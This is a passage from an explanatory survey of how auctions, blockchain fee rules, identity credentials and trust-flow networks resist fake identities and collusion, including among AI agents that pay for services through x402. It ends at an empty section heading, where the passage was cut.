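Most Bitcoin miners nevertheless join pools. Bitcoin gives the whole reward for a block to one miner, chosen with probability proportional to computing power, so a small miner might wait many years for a first payment. If two equal miners pool their power and split the rewards, each has twice the chance of receiving half as much. The average is the same, but a risk-averse miner prefers the pool. Chen and colleagues prove that for risk-averse miners, no symmetric rule that pays the whole reward to one miner can be both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof, unless it pays nothing. Paying every miner a fixed share of each block would remove this reason to pool, but the network would have to collect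 many partial solutions to the mining puzzle to estimate the shares.

Proportional rules treat every unit of stake equally, regardless of who holds it. A principal with 90% of the stake therefore receives 90% of the reward and decides every stake-weighted vote alone. Mazorra and Della Penna add that participants do best by locking up all their money, and that they may borrow to lock up more.

If participants have to spend the money instead of locking it up, as miners spend it on electricity, they use up most of the reward's value competing for it. When ten equal participants compete for a reward of 10 that is divided in proportion to spending, each spends 0.9 in equilibrium and receives 1, so together they keep 1 of the 10 units. They would keep the same amount if they competed by buying extra names for a reward split equally among names.

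### Posted prices and burned fees

A seller can remove the incentive both to use false names and to collude by fixing the price. Suppose the seller has enough items for everyone and offers them at 6 each. Jana, Karl and Lena, who value an item at 10, 8 and 5, would gain nothing from a bidding ring because nobody's bid affects anyone else's price. A second name would only let them buy a second item at the same price. Goldberg and Hartline (2005), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, showed that to prevent any group of bidders from gaining in total by lying together, a seller essentially has to set each bidder's price in advance, without regard to the other bids.

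The seller has to guess the right price, and at 11 nobody would buy. If there is only one item, Jana and Karl both want it at 6, so the seller has to draw lots. Jana can then pay Karl to stay away, which raises their expected combined gain from 3 to 4. Either of them could also enter the draw under several names.

A fixed price alone does not prevent a deal between a buyer and whoever runs the sale, such as a block producer. Suppose a place in a block costs 6 and Lena's transaction is worth 5 to her. If the producer keeps the fee, Lena can pay 6 and secretly get 3 back, so she gains 2 and the producer gains 3. If the network burns (destroys) the fee, the producer would have to pay the refund from its own money, and the two together would lose 1.

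Ethereum's EIP-1559 burns its base fee. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) cites Roughgarden's proof that if the price is fixed and fully burned, and every block has room for everyone willing to pay, then users do best by bidding honestly, the block producer does best by following the rules, and no coalition of the producer and some users can gain from a side deal.

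Chung and Shi prove that if honest bidding is optimal and the producer cannot gain from a deal with even one user, the producer must receive none of the fees, so any fees users pay must be burned. When honest bidding is optimal, a winner's payment does not depend on the exact size of the winning bid. If the producer's income did depend on it, the user could choose whichever winning bid paid the producer most, and they could split the gain. The same reasoning applies to losing bids. At the threshold where a bid starts to win, the user is nearly indifferent between winning and losing, so any jump in the producer's income there would also make a deal worthwhile. Lowering every user's bid to zero, one after another, therefore leaves the producer's income unchanged. When all bids are zero there are no fees to collect, so the producer's income must also have been zero under the original bids.

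Blockchains can afford to burn the proceeds because block producers also receive a fixed reward for each block. An ordinary seller who had to burn the proceeds would have no reason to hold a sale.

### Why full blocks allow side deals

Burning no longer solves the problem when demand can exceed the space in a block. Chung and Shi prove that, in this case, any rule that makes honest bidding optimal and prevents deals between the producer and one user must reject every transaction, even when the block has room.

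Suppose a rule accepts a user's bid of 5. Now add more users than the block can hold, each with a transaction worth 5.01, so at least one must lose. The producer can ignore the other new users and let this loser take the place of the user who bid 5. The loser then pays at most 5 and gains at least 0.01. The producer gives up nothing, because it receives no fees.

*A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) proves that a rule that resists every deal between the producer and two users also resists deals with any number of users, under a mild assumption about how the rule breaks ties. So if a larger coalition can profit, the producer can also profit with just two accomplices, though finding them may be hard, and on Ethereum the group has about 12 seconds per block to agree on a plan.

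For a block with a single place, Gafni shows that the rules that prevent side deals are exactly the first-price auctions with a burned reserve price. This result offers limited reassurance because its standard compares a side deal with the outcome when everyone bids their full value, which no sensible user does in a first-price auction. The standard also doesn't cover rings of users that exclude the producer. Chung and Shi set such rings aside because users come and go and have trouble finding one another, but a published contract like the one in the Stackelberg attack would solve that problem.

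Researchers have since looked for weaker but achievable standards. Chung and Shi's own proposal accounts for the possible cost of fake bids. On a blockchain like Bitcoin, nobody can retract a losing bid, so it may win a place in a later block and cost its owner money. In their burning second-price auction, a block might contain bids of 10, 8, 6 and 5. The top three win and pay 5 each, the producer receives 5, and the network burns the other 10. The producer could earn 0.90 more by adding a fake bid of 5.90, but might later have to pay the full 5.90 for it. To withstand larger coalitions, the auction must reject most eligible bids. Against a producer with five accomplices, it can accept at most a fifth of the eligible bids, chosen at random, and fewer if fake bids are likely to go uncharged.

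*Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) proposes another, weaker test of resistance to collusion, which assumes that a cartel must share its profits through a specific contract and that each user responds to the contract selfishly. A posted price based on prior knowledge of demand passes this test because the producer cannot expect to earn more from such a cartel, but it fails the stricter test, which lets the members coordinate perfectly.

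Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, allow coalitions to profit but require that nobody can harm an honest participant without also losing something. A second-price auction fails this test because Karl, who loses with a bid of 8, can bid 9.99 and raise Jana's price at no cost to himself. The reward that halves with every newcomer also fails it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when one producer controls the block, no rule can achieve all four of their aims: honest bidding by users, honest conduct by the producer, some income for the producer, and protection against harm from a coalition of the producer and one user. Any three are possible together, and all four are possible if a committee with an honest majority runs the sale. Their rule for this case posts a price, draws the winners at random from everyone willing to pay it, and gives the committee a small fixed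 sum. The committee needs a list of bids that nobody can censor and a source of randomness that nobody can bias.

Side deals can still be profitable under this rule. Suppose the price is 10, nobody would pay it without a side deal, and a committee of five would share 2 units if someone did. A user whose transaction is worth 9.50 can pay the 10 and lose 0.50, while two corrupt committee members gain 0.40 each. Together the three make a profit of 0.30, and nobody else is worse off.

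The rule is also less safe against false names than the proof suggests, because the proof assumes that a user's extra bids are worthless to that user. Suppose the price is 10, a user values a place at 20, and each bid has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn. One bid has an expected gain of 1. If the user can submit the same purchase from two accounts, and either would suffice, the expected gain rises to about 1.80, even though the user sometimes pays twice.

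### Mediators that withstand coalitions

Coalitions can also threaten a cooperative agreement from within. Monderer and Tennenholtz address this with a mediator that plays on behalf of the agents that delegate to it. In their strong mediated equilibrium, all the agents delegate, and no group of them can change its behaviour so that every member of the group gains.

Suppose three agents hold data, and sharing it lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 unit but raises each of the other two agents' payoffs by 2. The mediator shares on behalf of all three if all three delegate, and otherwise withholds for those who have delegated. If everyone delegates, each agent gains 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. An agent that leaves alone gains nothing. Two agents that leave together and share their data gain only 1 each. If all three leave, they cannot all gain more than 3. No group of any size can therefore make all its members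 better off by leaving. However, a mediator that did the same for bidders would be very effective at organising a bidding ring.

The mediator must be able to identify the three agents. If it accepts any three names, one agent can delegate under a false name that has no data and keep its real data to itself. The other two still share their data, so the cheating agent gains 4 instead of 3, while each honest agent gains only 1.

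### The rules compared

| Rule | Resists splitting | Resists merging | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward halves with every new name | Yes | No | 98% of the reward with ten participants |
| All items sold as one bundle | Yes, even if bidders can withdraw | No | Up to 90% of the value with ten items |
| Leveled Division Set | Yes, unless bidders can withdraw | No | Value, when more people should win than the rule allows |
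| Reward proportional to stake or work | Yes | Yes, unless miners are risk-averse and one takes the whole reward | Equality between rich and poor participants |
| Posted price, kept by the seller | Yes, if there is enough for everyone | Only among buyers, and only if there is enough for everyone | Sales, if the price is wrong |
| Posted price, fully burned | Yes, if there is enough for everyone | Yes, if there is enough for everyone | The seller's income |
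| Posted price with a random draw by a committee | Only if extra bids are worthless to the bidder | No, but coalitions cannot profit by harming others | Value, when the draw favours users who value a place less |
| Strong mediated equilibrium | No | Yes | Openness, because the mediator needs a list of the participants |

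## Making identities costly or tied to an accountable owner

A scheme that has to withstand free identities loses much of its value. The alternative is to charge for each identity or tie it to a person or firm that cannot easily get another.

### A fee that deters a second name

When a scheme splits a reward *R* equally among all names, a principal who faces *y* other names receives *R*/(1 + *y*) with one name and 2*R*/(2 + *y*) with two. The second name therefore adds

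2*R*/(2 + *y*) − *R*/(1 + *y*) = *Ry*/((1 + *y*)(2 + *y*)).

With a reward of 10 and three rivals, a second name brings in 30/20 = 1.5 before costs. A name costs 0.1 in Mazorra and Della Penna's example, so the second name makes a profit of 1.4. A fee above 1.5 per name would deter it, and would also deter a third and a fourth, because each further name adds less than the one before.

The fee has to grow with the reward. For a reward of 1,000, it must exceed 150. If the organiser left it at 1.6, Mazorra and Della Penna's equilibrium formula implies that each of four principals would use about 117 names.

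Honest participants pay the fee too, and in a large group it takes almost everything they receive. The table assumes a reward of 10.

| Participants | Equal share | Fee that just deters a second name | What each participant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.002 |

Charging a fee for each name does not deter extra names if the organiser puts the fees into the pot and divides it equally among the names. Each name's fee is then returned in full, so an extra name is as profitable as if it were free. The organiser can spend the fees on something else instead.

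A registration fee also deters less when the same name can collect more than one reward. Someone who pays 1.6 once and uses the name for a hundred rewards has paid 0.016 for each, so the organiser has to charge for every reward, not just for registration. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds that charging for accounts doesn't stop the most profitable kinds of abuse.

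A fee encourages real participants to merge, as does the reward that halves with every new name. Ten people who each pay 0.82 keep 1.82 in total, but they would keep 9.18 if they sent one representative.

### Computing power and locked money

Bitcoin uses a scheme called proof of work, in which a miner's chance of adding the next block depends on its computing power, however many identities it uses. Miners look for a number that, when hashed with the block's contents, gives a result below a set target. The only known method is trial and error, but anyone can check a winning number with a single calculation. Douceur had considered similar puzzles as a way for strangers to prove that they were distinct, and found that a party with ten times the resources could pass as ten. Proof of work leaves this advantage in place, so a miner with ten machines wins ten times as often as a miner with one.

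Miners pay for electricity whether or not they win, so maintaining influence has continuing costs, including for honest miners. Puzzles are a poor entry requirement for agents because one that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute takes far less time on specialised hardware. The attackers who want the most identities can therefore create each one fastest.

In proof of stake, which Ethereum uses, participants lock up the network's currency. The more they lock up, the more often they produce blocks and the more their votes count. They get the money back when they leave, so their main cost is the return they could have earned elsewhere. A refundable deposit is therefore a much weaker deterrent than a fee of the same size. At 5% interest a year, locking up money for a month costs about 0.42% of it. A scheme with a reward of 10 would have to demand a month-long deposit of 360 from every participant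 to make a second name cost 1.5.

Capital is also easy to divide or pool. Ethereum requires at least 32 ether for each validator. Someone with 320 ether can run ten validators or, since May 2025, put everything into one, and has the same voting weight either way. People with less than 32 ether can join a pool that runs validators for them. The number of validators is therefore a poor estimate of the number of owners.

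Neither proof of work nor proof of stake distinguishes a ring from a single rich participant. Several real miners or stakers who together control enough power to rewrite the record or block other people's transactions can agree to do so, even though each has honestly paid for their share.

### Deposits lost on misconduct

A deposit deters more if its owner can lose it. Slashing means destroying some or all of a deposit when someone proves that its owner broke a rule. Without a deposit, breaking a promise pays if the gain *g* exceeds the cost *c* of a new name plus the value *L* of the lost reputation. If the deposit is *D* and the chance of proof is *p*, default pays only if

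*g* > *c* + *L* + *pD*.

In the data-sharing example, an agent gains 1 unit by withholding its data. If names are free and strangers trust newcomers, a deposit of just over 1 unit is enough to deter withholding when every breach is detected. If only one breach in ten is detected, the deposit has to exceed 10 units.

Ethereum slashes a validator that signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two votes that contradict each other. Any computer can verify the offence from the two signatures, without knowing who ran the validator or why it signed both. The penalty grows if many validators commit such offences within a few weeks. The larger penalty applies equally to one principal whose validators misbehave together and to a ring of separate owners, so nobody has to work out which of the two was responsible.

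Most of the misconduct that concerns a commitment scheme leaves no contradictory signed messages as evidence. Two accounts with the same owner need not sign any. A bidder who takes money to stay out of an auction signs nothing there, and validators can accept a bribe to vote in a way that Ethereum's rules allow. A contract can fine a bidder for not opening a bid or a client for paying late, because the blockchain shows that the opening or the payment is missing. But somebody has to judge an agent's work before the agent can be fined for doing it poorly, and the judge may be another identity of one of the parties.

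### One credential per person

A scheme can try to limit each person to one identity instead of charging for identities. Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as one that certifies that its issuer believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already issued one. For example, a government could issue one to everyone with a tax number.

A person enrols once and receives a credential after a check with some offline component, such as appearing in person or showing a passport. When the person later signs up for a service, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid credential and have not yet used it with this service. The proof reveals nothing else. The service sees only a pseudonym, which is different for every service. Even if two services and the issuer pool their records, they cannot use the credential to match the pseudonyms.

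Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that none gains too much power. This weakens the limit, because a person who enrols with five issuers has five credentials. If a principal used all five in the reward scheme with three single-name rivals, its share would rise from 2.50 to 6.25. A scheme that counts people could accept credentials from only one issuer, but it would then exclude everyone that issuer had missed or turned away. It would also depend on the issuer not creating credentials for itself.

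People can also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service does not limit how often a person can use a credential. People would verify an account and hand it to an AI system, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. Limiting each credential to one account does not stop lending, but the attacker then has to find a new lender for each extra name and pay what that lender charges. In the reward scheme with three rivals, an attacker would pay up to 1.5 for the first extra name.

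Many lenders might accept much less. Someone who never planned to use the scheme loses almost nothing by lending a credential for use in it, and if the scheme bans the borrower, other services don't find out. The privacy that protects honest users therefore also keeps the price of borrowed credentials down. Issuers can raise the price by making credentials expire or asking holders to verify themselves again, so that an attacker needs the lender's help repeatedly, but honest users have to go through the same checks. Strict rules for replacing lost credentials would also burden honest users, but if replacement is too easy, people can sell a credential, report it lost and get another.

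The evidence on credential lending comes from comparable markets rather than from credentials. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to suggest a price, but people clearly buy accounts in bulk.

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on government papers would exclude them at first. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. The privacy guarantee covers only the credential, so a website can still recognise visitors by their browsers or trick them into uploading a passport for a supposed extra check.

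### Personhood credentials in 2026

The largest system of this kind in 2024 was World, then called Worldcoin, which had announced 6 million sign-ups by July of that year. In 2022, Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members and Idena had several thousand. World checks people by photographing their irises with a device called the Orb. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though they later lifted some of these restrictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, do not endorse any particular system in their paper.

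World has since turned towards businesses and AI agents. The foundation behind it raised $52.5 million in July to bring its credential to organisations, consumers and agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In September it released free software for zero-knowledge proofs on phones, which McConvey describes in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026) as a tool for age checks and digital identity. In October it launched tools for banks that combine checks for a live person with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

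These launches don't show how many people can prove they are human. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that people who download the app must still visit an Orb for proof of personhood.

A person could also use a credential to vouch for agents. A marketplace could then see that several agents belong to one principal without learning who that is. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer who uses several personas to make low offers, so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth. This trick would fail if the marketplace could link the offers. The method works less well for firms, because a company with a hundred employees could have each of them vouch for a different agent.

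### Binding an agent to its owner

Other designs tie each agent to someone who answers for it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose one and illustrate it with an agent that buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner's device scans the owner's face, fingerprint or iris and stores a numerical template in the agent's configuration file.
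2. An approved institution checks the owner's identity and signs a credential. With it, the owner proves to a smart contract that they passed the check, without giving a name. The contract creates an account with the owner's public key and a list of the owner's agents.
3. The owner's computer derives an identifier for the agent from its program code, its configuration, the owner's user ID and a readable name. The contract adds the agent to the owner's list and creates a public record that points back to the owner.
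4. Before the purchase, the agent drafts a permission that states the task, what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The owner passes another biometric check and signs it.
5. The agent sends the merchant's agent this permission and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof establishes that a face scan matched the template, that the configuration is the registered one, and that the registered program carried out every step in order.
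6. The merchant's agent checks the proof against the public record. It also checks the permission's signature, expiry date and scope, and whether the owner has revoked it.

If the agent consults a language model on another company's server, the proof shows which server the answers came from, but not how the model produced them. For the face check, the proof covers the comparison but not the camera, so someone who copied the configuration file could submit the stored template as a fresh scan, unless the device also certifies that it has just scanned a live person. An owner who wants to rent out an agent can also pass the check for the customer.

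### Who answers for an agent and how many agents they run

The merchant now knows that the agent has an accountable owner, but not how many other agents that owner has. The registration procedure does not limit the number. Registering another agent uses 507,763 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, which is about 24 times as much as a simple payment. The price of gas depends on how busy the network is, not on what the extra agent could earn.

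An auction could use the public records to admit one agent per owner, but this works only if each owner has only one account. Proof that an owner passed an identity check does not show that they haven't already passed it under another account, so the check would also have to produce a tag that stays the same whenever the same person registers. Firms raise a further problem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the registered user is the sales division of a laptop retailer, so a company with ten divisions might count as ten owners. A company can also found subsidiaries that each pass an honest check.

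*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) separates impersonation from mass registration more explicitly. Its design combines a digest of the agent's model, statistics on its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a signed delegation from its owner. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Trades above $10,000 are delayed by about 13 minutes so that she can still revoke the permission.

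Ramil and colleagues prove a theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but note afterward that it covers only impersonation. An attacker cannot pass as an existing agent without its private key, but can still register a thousand new agents, each with a valid key. The only protection against this is the cost of registration, which they call prohibitive for high-volume attacks but do not quantify. Elsewhere they assume that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost. Both statements can hold only if registering in bulk costs far more than an attacker gains from it, which depends on the scheme.

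The model digest doesn't help count owners, because every agent running the same release has the same digest. Owners can register with an email address or a pseudonymous key, so one person can appear as several owners. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their design can establish liability but cannot force anyone to pay more than the agent's collateral. To recover the rest, a victim has to go to court, and the court needs to know who is behind the pseudonym.

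Both designs use Verifiable Credentials, a format for signed digital statements. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, made version 2.0 an official recommendation in May 2025. An issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks the signature. The issuer decides whether a holder may get a second credential. The government of British Columbia already issues a credential similar to those Adler and colleagues propose.

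Reid and colleagues list agent identity among the gaps that standards bodies still need to fill. Organisations that share a marketplace under agreed rules can fill this gap themselves by admitting one agent from each member and checking the members' company records, but the open internet has no comparable authority.

### Rings whose members are all real

Even if every bidder in an auction has paid a fee, shown a personhood credential and registered an accountable owner, Jana, Karl and Lena can still agree that only Jana will bid. These checks would not reveal the agreement, because the three are different people using one name each, and none has signed contradictory statements.

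Identity checks could make a bidding ring of strangers more profitable. Such a ring has to destroy much of its gain to keep members from enrolling twice. It could avoid this loss by using its smart contract to require a personhood credential from every recruit, just as an honest service would. Adler and colleagues note that issuers may be able to choose which services to support, so an issuer could refuse a ring that it recognised.

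Participants outside a ring may be unable to detect it from what they can see. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that schedule meetings for professors and students. In some runs of one experiment, an adversary reconstructed a professor's weekly calendar by having five students' agents each ask the professor's agent about one weekday, then combining the answers. Each request looked harmless, and an identity check would have found five real students. Chugh and colleagues propose a system in which identity is only the lowest of five layers, with conversation rules and a layer for investigation and penalties above it.

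Identity is more useful once an investigator suspects a ring. If each account has a known owner, the investigator can compare the same owners' bids across many auctions, a court can award damages beyond their deposits, and an expelled member cannot return under a new name. Personhood credentials that give each person a different pseudonym on every service provide only some of these benefits. They let a marketplace ban a member permanently, but a ring that moves between marketplaces appears in each as a new group of unrelated bidders.

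## Limiting fake identities' influence through payment and trust networks

An open marketplace can also let each principal create as many accounts as they like, but limit what those accounts can gain in total. It then doesn't need to identify the fake ones. It only has to track how much trust honest participants have placed in a group of accounts, because creating more accounts doesn't change that amount.

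### Why a score that everyone shares can be faked

Many reputation systems give each participant a single score that everybody sees, such as the average of an agent's ERC-8004 reviews. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful score of this kind is Sybil-proof if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings or payments and not on the participants' identities.

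A seller near the bottom of the ranking can defeat a symmetric ranking rule by copying the whole market. The seller invents a fake counterpart for every participant and has the fakes rate one another exactly as the real participants have. The rule gives the top seller and its fake counterpart the same score because their ratings follow the same pattern, so the low-ranked seller now controls an identity tied for first place. Loiseau (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that symmetric rules are vulnerable even if an attacker can create only one extra identity.

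A score computed from one buyer's point of view can avoid this problem. The fake market also contains a copy of the buyer, but the real buyer knows which one it is and can start the calculation from its own past dealings, which an attacker cannot forge. The rest of the calculation must still be hard to manipulate.

### Maximum flow and cuts

Suppose Rosa trusts Sven with 15 units and Tara with 12. Sven trusts one of an attacker's accounts with 10, and Tara trusts another with 10. The maximum flow from Rosa to the attacker is the largest total that could travel along all the paths without exceeding any link's limit. Here it is 20, with 10 through Sven and 10 through Tara.

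A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate Rosa from the attacker. All flow between them must cross the cut, so it can't exceed the cut's total capacity. The links from Sven and Tara to the attacker form a cut with a capacity of 20. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

Now the attacker adds 10,000 accounts that trust one another with 1,000 units each. None of the new links crosses the cut, so the flow from Rosa to any of these accounts is still at most 20. To raise that limit, the attacker has to persuade an honest participant to place more trust in one of its accounts.

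But this limits only the score of each name. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can still profit from the sum of many names' scores. If all 10,000 names have a score of 20 and Rosa spends 20 with each, she loses 200,000.

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) limits fraud in marketplaces like eBay, where one fraudster had used 260 accounts and invented feedback to steal more than $717,000. It links accounts that have traded successfully, and each link's capacity is the total value of those trades. The marketplace flags a purchase if its price exceeds the maximum flow through these links between buyer and seller. Otherwise it puts capacity equal to the price on hold until the buyer reports how the trade went, so a seller can't use the same trust to cheat several buyers at once. If the buyer complains,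 the marketplace permanently removes that capacity. A group of accounts can therefore steal no more than the value of its past honest trades with outsiders, as long as its victims complain.

### What agents' payments reveal

AI agents already leave a record that can be used to build such a network. Under x402, a widely used payment protocol, a website responds to an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold its value against the dollar, and a service called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain.

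*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 days of x402 payments, from March 23 to August 26, 2026. About 163,000 buyers made 66 million payments to about 50,000 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Many x402 payments do not come from real customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 137 million of them, made on the Base blockchain over 280 days. In 21%, a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that shared a funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.5 million payments to a single account, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them.

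Some of these groups may be platforms that hold wallets for their customers, so the figures don't measure fraud. They do show that the number of payments is weak evidence of demand. Facilitators pay the transaction fees, which would total only about $356,000 for all 137 million payments.

### Three ratings based on payments

Anduin, the system that Ramji and colleagues propose, recommends providers that a buyer hasn't tried. Suppose Rosa has paid a translation service $4. Two of its other customers also use a mapping service that is new to her. One of them has paid $8 to each service and the other $1 to each. Anduin can rate the mapping service for Rosa in three ways:

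- The flow rating is the maximum flow from Rosa through the translation service and its customers to the mapping service. Her own $4 is the narrowest point, so the rating is 4.
- The summation rating lets each customer use Rosa's $4 separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies Rosa's $4 by the number of customers the two services share, which is two, and then calculates the maximum flow. The rating is 8.

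An attacker who wants Rosa to choose a fake mapping service can invent customers and have them pay that service any amount, because the attacker gets the money back. But the fake customers also have to pay the honest translation service, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three ratings, an attacker who spends *m* dollars at providers the buyer already uses can reach a rating of at most *m*, however many fake identities the attacker creates. To beat the real mapping service's amplified rating of 8, the attacker has to spend more than $8 at those providers.

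Collaborative filtering, the standard method behind shopping recommendations, would count the customers that the two services share. An attacker can beat a count of two by inventing three customers who each make one tiny payment to both services. The attack works even though this method, too, starts from Rosa's own dealings, so a personal viewpoint alone does not prevent it.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after a cutoff date. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first and what an attacker would have to spend to place a fake provider near the top for all 813 buyers.

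| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The flow rating is inaccurate because many providers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending. It produced ties for 78% of buyers. The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, and its accuracy rises to 23.6% if large payments count for less. First place costs 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering.

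However, an attacker can choose to deceive only one buyer. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. Whether this deters an attacker depends on how much they can earn from the buyer afterwards.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, but an attacker could become one by selling the buyer something useful for a cent. If the attacker owns the translation service, it also gets back whatever its invented customers spend there. With 100 invented customers, the fake mapping service could reach a summation or amplified rating of 400 for little more than the transaction fees. The flow rating still could not exceed Rosa's $4, so it is the safest of the three if one of her providers is dishonest, although it is the least accurate.

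The test may also have counted payments between wallets with a common owner. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that wallets made to themselves, but they don't describe removing these. If some of the 813 buyers were an operator's own wallets, the ratings got credit for predicting that operator's scripted payments. The 813 are also less than 1% of the 136,646 buyers in the data, and recommendations may work less well for the rest. Anduin can recommend a provider only if that provider shares customers with one the buyer already uses. In Ling and colleagues' data, a typical pair among the 40 accounts that received the most payments had no customers in common.

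### Reserving trust for each payment

Anduin ranks providers but does not limit how much a buyer spends with them. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, adapt the 2011 marketplace design to do this for agents, with a smart contract instead of a marketplace operator. A payment works as follows:

1. The buyer's software looks for paths of trust from the buyer to the provider with enough free capacity for the payment.
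2. The contract checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that much capacity on every link, all in one step. No other payment can use this capacity in the meantime.
3. The buyer rates the service. A good rating frees the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, worth the amount of the payment. A bad rating destroys the reserved capacity. A neutral rating, or none before the deadline, only frees it.

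If Rosa pays 8 units to one of the attacker's names, only 12 of the 20 units in the cut remain for payments to all the attacker's other names, so at any moment the attacker can take at most 20 units from all honest agents combined. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake names to networks with a fixed cut. The amount at risk stayed the same, but it grew 10,000-fold under scores based on the number or value of good reviews.

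The same approach can limit votes, and Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system that does this. It could also protect a conditional pledge such as "I contribute if ten others do". If each signature used up one unit of trust, an attacker whom honest agents trusted with one unit could add only one name to the count.

### Malicious buyers

Because complaints destroy capacity, a malicious buyer can use them to damage the network. Suppose a path can have up to six links. The attacker buys something for 10 units from an honest provider and praises it, which creates a link with a capacity of 10 from the attacker to that provider. The attacker then makes another purchase of 10 along a path that starts with this link and continues over five links between honest agents. Complaining about this purchase destroys the attacker's link and removes 10 units of capacity from each of the five honest links.

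The attacker has paid honest providers 20 units to destroy 50 units of trust. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage per unit paid to honest agents is at most one less than the number of links allowed in a path. That limit is five in this example, and a more careful count lowers it to four. The limit uses total payments, without subtracting refunds or the value of what the attacker bought, so the attack may cost much less than the payments suggest.

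Shorter paths reduce the damage fake identities can do but also block honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. Only 13 went through when each payment was limited to a single path of at most two links, compared with 50 when it could use up to eight paths of at most ten links. Of the 50 that still failed, 44 would have failed however long the paths were. In a denser simulated market, the looser limits let every payment through.

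A malicious buyer can also block payments without complaining, by repeatedly reserving capacity and waiting for the deadline to free it. If it buys from one of its own identities, it gets its money back. Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to later work.

Paying a provider over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, and longer routes cost more. The fee may be acceptable for a $20 purchase, but it is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

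### Newcomers

AgentValve assumes that a set of starting nodes is honest, and these nodes extend the first trust to others. A new provider can buy trust from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. Someone who pays 5 units under a new name can then take 5 from a buyer, but makes no profit if the buyer complains. The starting nodes resemble the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary, but they only have to limit how much trust they give out, not check that every name belongs to a different party.

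In the earlier marketplace design, newcomers can instead ask friends to vouch for them, which puts the friends' own links at risk, or place money in escrow. Anduin has no ratings to show a buyer who has made no payments, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with a list of approved providers. A new provider remains unrated for a buyer until another customer who shares a provider with that buyer tries it. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, honest newcomers bear the burden.

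### Patient attackers

An attacker can also earn trust honestly and then abuse it. In the marketplace of Post and colleagues, a seller with $1,000 of honest sales can then steal $1,000. If those sales were profitable, building trust cost the seller nothing. The system limits the loss, but an agent like the one in Gatta and colleagues' model could still profit.

AgentValve's limit also covers only what an attacker can take at one time. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and the attacker can take another 20 units. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

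Anduin's attack costs have a similar gap, because they count every payment to an honest provider as a loss. An attacker that needs translations anyway can buy them from Rosa's provider and build up its rating at no extra cost. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the number of days on which a buyer paid a provider, rather than the dollars paid. This raised the amplified rating's accuracy to 25.5% and would force attackers to wait. But one tiny payment a day would be enough, and at the average fee of $0.017, an invented customer could make daily payments for 90 days for about $1.50 in fees.

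### Coalitions of established participants

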